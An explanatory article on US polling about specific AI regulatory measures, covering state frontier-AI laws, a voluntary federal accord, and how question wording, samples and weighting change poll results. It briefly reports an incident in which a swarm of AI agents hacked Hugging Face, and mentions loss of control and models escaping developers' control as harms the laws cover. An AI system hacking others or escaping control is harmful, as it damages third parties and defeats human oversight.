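# Public support for specific AI regulatory measures

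## The measures, the laws behind them and the polls

Pollsters in the United States have asked for years whether government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Since at least 2023, some have also asked about specific measures, such as safety tests, audits, licences, a new agency, liability for damage and mandatory accident reporting. Legislators are working on many of the same measures. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws regulating the developers of the most capable models, but Congress had passed nothing comparable.

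Large majorities want more AI regulation in general, but this is limited evidence of support for any specific rule, because the rules differ greatly in what they would require companies to do. Most of them concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few developers build.

### What each measure would require

Mandatory pre-release testing would require a company to check a new frontier model for dangerous abilities or failures before selling it, for example by measuring how much the model helps a novice trying to make a biological weapon. A testing law may require only the check and leave open whether a bad result keeps the model off the market.

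An independent audit is an examination of a company's models or safety practices by a body the company does not control. The auditor might use test records to check whether staff followed the company's written safety plan. An audit differs from testing because a company can test its models thoroughly without an outside auditor, and an auditor can review records without running any tests. Poll questions can combine the two. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), an advocacy group's list of surveys, includes a Gallup question on whether independent experts should conduct safety tests and evaluations, which could describe either measure.

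Licensing requires developers to hold a government permit to build or release certain models. Release approval requires official clearance for each new model, even from a licensed developer. One licence could cover five models in a year, but each would need its own release approval, much as every new drug does. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute, a group that wants stricter rules, combined several of these ideas in one poll question. According to Public Citizen's summary, the proposal included both safety and security standards for advanced models and approval by a government board before release, so respondents could not give separate answers on the standards and the board.

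Incident reporting is a duty to tell a public authority when a model causes, or nearly causes, serious harm. Developer liability is the legal duty of the company that made the model to pay damages or penalties for that harm. For example, in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). A reporting rule governs how soon OpenAI has to tell the government about such an event, while a liability rule governs what it owes the people it harmed, which could be millions even if it reported on time. Reporting laws carry fines too, but these are for failing to report, and a company can incur one even if nobody got hurt.

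Disclosure rules, which require a developer to publish its safety plan, are less demanding than any of these measures. Lawmakers often pair them with whistleblower protection, so that employees don't lose their jobs for revealing that the company is ignoring its plan.

The remaining proposals concern who makes the rules. A dedicated agency would write the test standards, receive the reports or issue the permits, but creating one would not by itself oblige developers to do anything. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, can cancel existing duties. In 2025 Congress considered one form of it, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and an executive order that December had a similar aim.

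### Where the law stood in December 2026

California went first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. SB 53's main provisions cover published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and a 15-day deadline for incident reports (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows the Californian law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, according to a guide by the insurance publisher IRMI. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it.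 The act requires testing partly through these frameworks, since a developer must carry out whatever tests its framework promises.

New York gives frontier developers of any size 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Such incidents include the loss of control over a model and the theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if either leads to death or injury. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the state's public records law does not cover these reports, so officials may learn of an incident that the public never hears about. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

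The registration section of the RAISE Act, published as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which it must renew every two years. The requirement resembles a licence, but a developer that properly files its information and pays its share of the costs does not need an official to judge its model safe. The state opened the register on 10 November 2026. A week later the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

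Illinois went further on audits with SB 315, which also starts in 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

Licensing and release approval had no comparable legal basis. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give national security agencies early access to their models, but the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Liability was mostly a matter for the courts. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it is hard to say who is liable for what without concrete rules, and describes a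 class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack that relies partly on a computer fraud statute.

The nearest federal counterpart to the state laws is a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. The text includes the line "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it and describes it as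 a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked.

The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to hold the board committee meetings by the January date, according to the White House wording reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The task force had already told the companies in October to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On paper, a frontier developer in late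 2026 faced something like auditing and incident reporting from Washington as well as from the states, but the federal and state consequences for a company that did neither were different.

### Who asks the questions

Universities and news organisations run many of the general surveys. Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, the University of Southern California (USC), Fox News, Reuters (with the polling company Ipsos), Gallup and the Pew Research Center have all asked national samples about AI. Questions about particular measures come more often from organisations with a stake in the answer. The AI Policy Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Common Sense Media, which concentrates on children and technology, all want stricter rules. The Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative think tank that works on marriage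 and childhood, has polled on whether Congress should block state AI laws. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, prefers one national standard to a set of state ones.

These sponsors usually hire polling firms to do the interviews. YouGov did the fieldwork for the AI Policy Institute in August 2023 and for the Institute for Family Studies in November 2025, and Echelon Insights did it for Common Sense Media in May 2025. Clients of the same firm can expect similar samples, so a sponsor influences a poll mainly by choosing the questions, their wording and which results to publicise. Organisations that compile polls also choose which results to present. Public Citizen gathered about two dozen polls under headings that are nearly all unfavourable to the AI industry. Such a list can give readers a lopsided picture even if every number in it is correct.

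The polls also sample people differently. The Annenberg center uses a probability-based panel, which it recruits at random from the population. YouGov uses an opt-in panel of people who signed up to take online surveys, and weights their answers to correct for ways they differ from the population. Some polls cover all adults and others only registered or likely voters, which matters when a campaign compares percentages from two polls.

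### The general wish for more regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the clearest baseline, because it prints the exact question wording with the results. Between 17 February and 20 March 2026, the center asked 1,330 adults whether the government had so far done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Of those surveyed, 65% said "too little", 26% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much". Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% said "too little".

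When the Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated the question in June and July, mostly with the same people, the share rose to 68%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Far more Democrats (80%) than Republicans (58%) agreed. But most of the Republicans who disagreed were content with things as they stood, and only 9% of all Republicans thought the government had done too much.

Polls from the autumn also found majority support for more AI regulation. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found in October that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025, and stood at 74% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans and 56% among independents. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 7 October found that most voters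 want the government to write new regulations for AI, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

The highest of these "too little" figures comes from *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026). In October, 76% of the 2,980 Americans surveyed said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 68% of Republicans. The survey came from USC Annenberg's center for climate journalism, not the Annenberg center in Pennsylvania. Part of the gap between the two centers' figures may reflect a real change in opinion, since the Hugging Face hack and the White House accord both happened between their surveys. Part may also come from the USC survey's other questions, about data centers and trust in large technology companies, which could have made people favor stricter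 regulation.

A supermajority here means at least two thirds of all respondents, including those who were unsure. The 68% and 76% meet that threshold, while the 65% and 66% fall just short. Each Annenberg wave has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so these shortfalls are too small to mean much. We can say with some confidence that a clear majority wanted more regulation throughout 2026, and that the accord did not end that demand.

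A legislator considering a licensing bill still learns very little about it from this result. Respondents judge "too little" against whatever they believe the law to be, and a Californian, who has lived under SB 53 since January, gets the same question as someone in a state with no such law. The Annenberg question also doesn't specify which government has done too little. One person may give that answer because Congress has done nothing and another because a state legislature has done nothing, and the two could take opposite sides in a vote on preemption.

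The general question also doesn't show what people want the government to regulate. When Navigator Research asked for respondents' top two concerns about AI, 44% picked safety and security, which covered cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons. The economy and effects on society, such as fake content and students failing to develop skills, each drew 35%. Pre-release tests for biological weapons would not address concerns about students' skills. In the USC survey, 78% said the government was doing too little to regulate data centers, almost the same share as for AI itself. This is consistent with a broad distrust of the industry that no single rule would satisfy.

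"More regulation" can mean a rule as light as requiring developers to report an accident within 72 hours, or as strict as barring them from releasing a model without a permit. People who don't ask for more regulation also don't necessarily oppose a given rule. Gallup's 2025 survey, in Public Citizen's list, found that 97% of Americans think AI safety and security should be subject to rules, far more than the roughly two thirds who want more regulation. Some of the people who are content with the present amount would presumably support an incident-reporting law if a pollster described one to them.

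Poll questions with vaguer terms get larger majorities but are less useful for choosing between measures. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, just before the White House accord, and Claims Journal reports that 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Both a senator arguing for a licensing statute and a White House official defending the voluntary accord could cite that figure without misquoting the poll.

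## How question wording changes the result

Two surveys taken about a week apart in June 2026 found different levels of support for checking AI models before release. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found 89% in favour when it asked 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June whether AI companies should have to submit their most powerful systems to independent evaluators before deployment. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) found 71% in favour when it asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June about a bill that would make companies run safety tests before release.

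Verasight reports a margin of error of 2.8 points and the institute reports 4.2, so chance alone is very unlikely to produce an 18-point gap. Opinion probably didn't move that far in eight days either. Most of the gap must come from differences in the pollsters' methods, from recruiting respondents to weighting their answers.

### Who answers

Verasight, which sponsored its own survey, recruits its panel by writing to random addresses, texting random phone numbers and targeting people online. The AI Policy Institute bought its respondents from opt-in panels through the supplier Cint Exchange, according to its survey report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

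Opt-in panels have a poor record on questions with known answers. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared six online surveys, conducted in 2021 with nearly 30,000 adults, with government data on subjects such as voting and health. The average error in the three opt-in samples was about twice that in the three probability-based ones. No government data exist on what people think of AI testing, so the study can't show how far off an opt-in poll on that subject is, or in which direction. Pollsters disagree about how much the distinction still matters. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that random recruitment no longer signals accuracy. Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of survey.

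The institute checked its method once, in 2023, by paying YouGov to repeat a set of its questions word for word. The results were close, which is some reassurance about the supplier, but YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so any bias common to opt-in panels would appear in both sets of results.

The two surveys also covered different populations, but this probably doesn't help explain the gap. An adult sample includes more nonvoters, who tend to be less enthusiastic. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), only 55% of those who had voted for neither Trump nor Kamala Harris in 2024 supported the testing bill, and 32% were not sure. If the institute had surveyed all adults, support would probably have been below 71%.

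Most of the difference between the surveys comes from young respondents. Among people aged 65 and over, Verasight found 94% support and the institute found 83%. Verasight found 84% support among respondents under 30, while the institute found 46% among those under 35. The institute's figure for young respondents comes from 215 people and could be off by about nine points, which is far too little to explain the gap. The published results don't show whether young people react more strongly to the arguments against a bill or the opt-in panels supplied unusual or careless young respondents.

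### What the question describes

Verasight described its proposal in one line and gave no reason to oppose it. The institute told people that Congress was considering a bill and summarised each side's case. Supporters say testing would prevent large-scale harm and stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe technology, while opponents say it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. The proposals also differ, because Verasight's would bring in outside evaluators and the institute's bill would have companies do the testing. A person who doesn't trust AI companies could reasonably support Verasight's proposal and have doubts about the institute's.

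The institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, so its survey provides evidence on the effect of wording. Five questions were forced choices between two policies, and three asked whether respondents supported or opposed a single proposal.

| Question | Format | For oversight | Against it, or for the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | Forced choice | 78% | 8% | 14% |
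| Bill requiring companies to test before release | Support or oppose | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Government focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | Forced choice | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | Forced choice | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | Forced choice | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Formal safety review under an executive order | Support or oppose | 65% | 19% | 15% |
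| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | Forced choice | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| National security tests by government experts | Support or oppose | 59% | 23% | 18% |

Oversight won in all eight versions of the question, by at least five to two. The AI Policy Institute concludes that support persists across framings, which is a fair reading of the direction of opinion. The size of the majority was much less stable, and support reached a supermajority in four of the eight versions.

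The eight questions also describe different policies, so the range of 59% to 78% doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. In the version with the lowest support, government experts test models under an existing arrangement with the companies, while in the version with 71% support, the law requires companies to do the tests. Some people may well want tests but not by the government.

The way a measure is described can also affect the parties differently. National security testing by the federal government, which Trump was then running, was supported by 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. A review process like the one for new drugs was supported by 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats. Each party group has about 350 people, so either gap could be partly chance. But the same people answered both questions, and Democrats went from nine points behind to 12 points ahead. The institute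 calls partisan differences "negligible", which is roughly true of its questions on average but not of every one.

To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster has to give different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. The AI Policy Institute says it used such split samples for several topics, but its crosstabs list about 1,007 answers to each of the eight versions, so every respondent apparently answered all eight. Before choosing between mandatory standards and no regulation, respondents had read several questions about bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which may have raised the 78%.

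Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a wording experiment from a June survey, on a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Half the respondents read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and half read that Senator Bernie Sanders had. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. Among Republicans, it fell from 59% to 48%. The overall five-point drop is close to what chance could produce in groups of about 845 people, but the Republican results suggest that a sponsor's name may matter considerably to supporters of the other party.

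### Which answers the question allows

Verasight's policy questions had four possible answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", and its results include no "not sure" responses. The institute offered "not sure", and 16% chose it on the testing bill. Excluding them raises support from 71% to 85% (71 divided by 84), only four points below Verasight's figure.

The missing answer may explain nearly all of the difference, but this calculation assumes that unsure people would split the same way as everyone else if they had to choose, and they might not. Support would have stayed at 71% if all of them had opposed the bill and reached 87%, still slightly below 89%, if all of them had supported it.

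A September 2024 poll hints at how unsure people might divide between support and opposition. YouGov interviewed 1,136 registered voters nationwide about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, for Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors. The group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports that 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were not sure. The next question was whether the governor should sign or reject the bill, and the results list no "not sure" answer. Support was two points higher on this question, at 80%, and opposition was eight points higher, at 20%. If the institute's unsure respondents had divided in the same proportions, support for its testing bill would have been about 74%, and most of the gap with Verasight would remain.

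The comparison is imperfect, since a person can like a bill and still not want the governor to sign it. But it does show that we can't drop the unsure respondents and treat support among the rest as the true level of support. Economic Security Project Action, which commissioned the poll, chose the higher figure for its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

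On the institute's testing bill, people without a college degree were also more likely to choose "not sure" than graduates (19% against 11%). Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of respondents supported independent review, 53% strongly and 36% with plain "support". A good part of that 89% may be mild leanings that the question's format turned into support. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies, 35% chose "not sure", which suggests that many respondents had weak views, though this is a harder question than whether someone should review a model.

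### Which alternative the question names

In a forced choice, the result depends on both options. For example, the institute asked about a ban that would make it illegal, for the time being, to build AI systems more powerful than existing ones until research proved them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

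Since the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of them must have chosen the ban in the first question but not the second. These people preferred the ban to no regulation but may not have wanted it much, so a headline saying that 63% of voters want to ban more powerful AI would be misleading.

The same problem affects the most favourable result for mandatory standards. The 78% who preferred standards to no regulation may include many people who would rather have a ban. The share who preferred standards to both other options is somewhere between 44% and 66%. The upper limit is the share who chose standards over a ban, and the lower limit is the smallest possible overlap between groups of 78% and 66% in the same sample. Even 66% is slightly short of a supermajority.

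The institute found a similar pattern when it asked whether respondents would allow new data centers in their community. When the data centers would have no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred to keep them out and 21% to allow them. When the AI systems in them would be subject to guardrails, 38% preferred to keep them out and 47% to allow them. The share who preferred to keep them out fell from 49% to 29% among Republicans and from 63% to 44% among Democrats.

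In that question, "guardrails" included safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules and support, such as retraining, for workers who lose their jobs. Some people may have changed their answer because of the support for workers while caring little about AI safety. The result shows that the alternative matters, but not which part of it changed people's minds.

A rule looks more popular when the alternative is weak. In the eight framings, only 8% chose "no regulation", which would have made users solely responsible for illegal activity, while 22% chose voluntary review and 24% chose company-led standards. These milder options are closer to what opponents of regulation usually propose, and to the voluntary accord the White House announced three months later. For a legislator choosing between a statute and the accord, the 65% who preferred required to voluntary review is therefore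 a better guide than the 78%.

### What weighting does to the answers

No survey panel matches the electorate exactly, so pollsters give some people's answers more weight than others'. The institute weighted its sample by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks.

The crosstabs show that weighting substantially changed the sample's racial and ethnic makeup. Only 55 of the 1,007 respondents (5.5%) were Hispanic, but they make up 11% of the weighted results, so each counted about twice on average. The sample had 185 Black respondents, or 18%, whom the institute weighted down to 11%. A few unusual people among the 55 could noticeably shift the Hispanic figures, which is a good reason not to quote them.

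Weighting changes the overall result only if the groups disagree. The 245 people who did not vote, or voted for someone other than Trump or Harris, were 24% of the raw sample but only about 7% after weighting, and they were much less likely to support the testing bill. A rough calculation from each group's published percentages suggests that weighting raised overall support from 68% to 71%. The adjustment is sensible for a poll of likely voters.

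### How to read the margin of error

Weighting also makes a result less precise. For a simple random sample of 1,007 people, the usual 95% margin of error for a percentage near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,007) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the value that gives the widest margin, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The institute reports a margin of 4.2 points instead. Squaring the ratio of the reported margin to the calculated one gives a design effect of about 1.8, which is the factor by which weighting and other features of the design increase the variance of a result. The 1,007 interviews therefore give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 550 people.

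The design effect depends on how uneven the weights are. YouGov's formula for it, published with its 2024 poll, is one plus the square of the weights' coefficient of variation (their standard deviation divided by their mean). The coefficient in that poll was 0.37, which gives a design effect of about 1.14. The institute's weights would need a coefficient of about 0.9 to produce its design effect. Probability panels can also have large design effects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports 1.67 for its June and July 2026 survey of 1,320 adults. Verasight's published margin of error implies about 1.4.

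The margin covers only the variation we would expect if a pollster drew many samples in the same way, not the error from a panel that consistently attracts unrepresentative people. YouGov's note on its 2024 poll lists selection bias among the errors that the margin leaves out. The American Association for Public Opinion Research goes further, calling it "misleading" to report a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample at all, in guidance that the pollster Gary Langer quoted at its conference in May (Langer, 2026). By that standard, the institute's margin of 4.2 points is best read as a minimum.

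The margin of error also doesn't account for agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement they read. This bias can inflate support in agree/disagree questions, as *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* notes. The bias is worse in poor samples. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) repeated an experiment on conspiracy beliefs and misinformation with a larger, higher-quality panel and found about a third as much of it.

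The institute's three highest results all come from agree/disagree statements with no opposing argument. In one, 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. In another, 84% agreed with a statement that asserted a serious risk of losing control of AI and then said Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. Someone who accepts the first half but doubts that Congress is the right body has no good answer. Both ideas probably have strong support, but these figures are not comparable with the 59% to 78% in the eight framings, where respondents saw an alternative or an objection.

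### SB 1047, a bill with 77% support and 28% support

Loaded wording can have a larger effect than anything in the June surveys. The clearest case is SB 1047, where both supporters and opponents had polls to cite. The bill would have made developers of the most powerful AI models test them for catastrophic risks and add safeguards. Fortune (2024) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after months of argument over whether it would drive AI companies out of California.

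The supporters' first poll came from the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that co-sponsored the bill. David Binder Research interviewed 800 likely voters between 18 and 22 May for its *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) and found 77% in favour. The question mentioned biological weapons and attacks on the power grid, then stated that the company "must add reasonable safeguards to prevent these risks". It did not mention any costs or objections.

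The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned its own poll. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reports that his firm, Bold Decision, interviewed 1,005 likely voters from 9 to 12 August and found that 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral. The question described a new state agency and said that small startups could face fines in the tens of millions for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". It also warned that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. It did not mention safety tests or catastrophic harm. Just before this question, respondents had read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in the state.

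That description was misleading as well as one-sided. According to The American Prospect, the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model, a threshold that excludes nearly any company people would call a small startup. A spokeswoman for the Chamber told the magazine that the question came directly from language in the bill. The supporters' wording described the bill more accurately but was also one-sided. YouGov lists giving people a reason to support only one side among the main concerns in survey design.

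The YouGov poll that found 78% support used almost the same description as David Binder Research. Their results differ by one point, even though David Binder Research interviewed Californians by phone and online in May and YouGov interviewed voters nationwide online in September. Bold Decision and David Binder Research both interviewed likely voters in California, less than three months apart, but their results differ by 49 points. Wording seems to have affected these results far more than the choice of sample.

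The best attempt at a neutral question about SB 1047 came from Daniel Colson, who ran the AI Policy Institute, and Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who disagreed with him and was sceptical of regulating AI. Their question described the bill's audits and new state board, then gave supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons alongside opponents' argument that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. In the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62% of 1,018 likely Californian voters polled on 13 and 14 September supported the bill and 25% opposed it. When the survey later named prominent people and organisations on each side, along with their arguments, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents.

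| Poll, 2024 | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 likely voters, California | 77% | Not reported |
| AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), July | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 likely voters, California | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action, September | 1,136 registered voters, national | 78% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball, September | 1,018 likely voters, California | 62% | 25% |

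The jointly written question produced a result close to the 59% the institute found on its own in July, when it also gave respondents arguments from both sides. About six in ten is therefore a better estimate of Californian support than either 77% or 28%, though both samples came from the institute and could share a bias.

Even within that July survey, support varied with the question. While 59% supported SB 1047, only 52% wanted Newsom to sign it and 47% wanted their own representatives to vote for it, mainly because more people were unsure. On another question, 60% called the bill "just right" and 25% said it was not aggressive enough, with no "not sure" answer in the results. An opponent could truthfully report that fewer than half of Californians wanted their representatives to vote for the bill, while a supporter could report that 85% thought it was about right or too weak.

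The reported margins of error don't help a reader choose between these polls. Bold Decision has the smallest of the five, 3.09 points, which is what the simple formula gives for 1,005 people without adjusting for weighting. The institute's July survey asked almost the same number of people a much fairer question, but its margin is 5.2 points.

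## Safety testing before release and independent audits

The SB 1047 polls asked about a whole bill. Polls about testing alone are simpler, but they often combine three questions: whether anyone should test a model before release, whether the law should require the tests, and who should carry them out. A person could want OpenAI's next model tested for bioweapons risks, think Congress should not require the tests, and trust a university laboratory more than OpenAI to run them. This person would support some of the proposals below and oppose others without being inconsistent.

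### Whether the law should require tests

The poll that comes closest to separating the first two questions covers only Republicans. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted by the polling company Morning Consult, surveyed 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May, with a margin of error of four points. Given three options, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced AI systems, 17% wanted companies to test their own systems voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing standards of either kind.

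In total, 88% of these Republicans chose an approach with some testing, but only 71% chose a legal requirement. It would be accurate to report that 88% of Republicans want safety tests, but wrong to cite that figure as support for a bill mandating them, because about one in five of those people passed over a legal requirement when it was offered.

The mandatory option required independent tests, while the voluntary option had companies test themselves. Republicans who wanted independent tests without a law, or a law that let companies test themselves, had no suitable answer. Some of the 71% may have cared more about independence than about the legal requirement. Earlier questions may also have encouraged them to choose mandatory tests, since they had already considered whether terrorists and hostile governments could exploit AI and had read that Trump was considering government tests.

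Americans for Responsible Innovation sponsored the poll and supported the law it asked about. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals* announces the results on the organization's behalf and mentions a letter the group had sent to the White House that week, recommending mandatory tests of frontier models for cyberattack and weapons risks.

In its June survey, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between voluntary and required federal testing of companies' most advanced AI models. Companies could decide whether to let the government test their models under the voluntary option, but would have to submit them before release under the required one. Voters preferred required review by 65% to 22%, with 14% not sure. This is the best single measure here of support for a mandate, because the government did the testing in both options and the main difference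 was the legal obligation. Required review had the support of 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans, but only 50% of voters under 35.

The two polls agree more closely than they seem to. The institute's figure for Republicans is nine points lower than the 71% in the Morning Consult poll, but the institute let people answer "not sure", while all 750 of Morning Consult's respondents picked one of the three approaches. Excluding those who answered "not sure", 72% of Republicans in the institute's poll picked required review, so the "not sure" option could explain most of the gap.

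The institute's testing bill, under which companies would run the tests themselves, did better, with 71% in favor and 13% opposed. The lower opposition may partly reflect the question's format. Someone who favors testing but would prefer no law requiring it could choose voluntary review in the forced choice, but could only support or oppose the bill. The same people answered both questions, so at least 9% of them preferred voluntary review but did not oppose the bill.

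On 2 June, eight days before the institute's interviews began, Trump signed the executive order adopting the less popular option, voluntary early access. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), the order gave the government 30 days of early access to certain frontier models, instead of the 90 days in earlier drafts, and expressly rejected mandatory licensing or preclearance. The institute's "voluntary review" closely resembled this policy. In another question, the institute still told people that White House officials were considering an order that could create a more formal review, which was probably out of date by then.

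The main argument for mandatory review is that companies can abandon a voluntary scheme. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, argues that AI labs can walk away from the present framework at any time, and that the public would not tolerate this in other industries with comparable safety risks. The institute's forced-choice question included neither this argument nor the usual objection that mandatory review slows companies down, so it measures people's preference before they hear either side's case.

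### Vetting by the White House

Support for government checks was highest in a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*. YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans on 7 May 2026, when the White House was still considering a formal review. Among voters, 82% supported the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral.

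The institute describes this as support for mandatory evaluations, which the White House was then considering. But vetting can also be voluntary, as in the June order. The 82% is therefore strong evidence that voters want the government to check AI models, but weaker evidence that they want it to force companies to submit them.

The headline ratio of 20 to 1 comes from dividing 82% support by 4% opposition, and it is unstable because the opposition figure is so small. In a sample of 1,000, chance alone could put opposition between about 3% and 5%, and the ratio between about 16 to 1 and 27 to 1. The ratio also leaves out neutral voters. If half of them came to oppose the proposal, it would fall to about 7 to 1 with no change in support.

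Presenting the proposal as a White House policy seems to have reduced support only slightly. As the institute expected, Harris voters were less keen on a Trump administration policy, but 79% of them still supported it, compared with 90% of Trump voters. In two further questions that did not present the idea as a White House policy, 88% of voters wanted AI systems evaluated for national security and 87% for their effects on the well-being of children and families, with about equal support from the two groups of voters. The association with the White House may explain the earlier 11-point gap, although these two questions also described a different proposal.

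The institute then listed 11 kinds of harm in random order, including harm to mental health, older people and privacy, and strong majorities wanted evaluations for every one. The institute concludes that the public has a wider view of AI safety than Washington's experts, who concentrate on security and finance. This may be right, but the institute specialises in family policy and chose a list of harms that could produce this result. Respondents also didn't have to rank the harms or accept any trade-off for testing more of them, so someone who thinks bioweapons matter far more than scams could easily say yes to both.

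The breadth of these answers still matters for anyone drafting a testing law, because frontier AI laws cover a much narrower set of harms. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the Illinois law covers mass casualties and large-scale property damage that a model contributes to by helping with weapons, carrying out attacks or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that worsened teenagers' depression could pass every test for these harms. Some of the parents among the 87% might feel misled if this was the only testing they got.

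### Why national security testing had the least support

Five weeks after the YouGov poll, the AI Policy Institute asked about national security tests by government experts and found 59% in favour, the lowest share among its questions on testing and review. The table compares this result with those from the institute's two other main questions.

| Question | Who tests | Legal force | Support | Against | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Independents in favour |
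|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing bill | Companies | Required | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% | 69% |
| Required or voluntary review | Government | Required, in the option that won | 65% | 22% | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| National security tests | Government experts | Not stated | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% | 56% |

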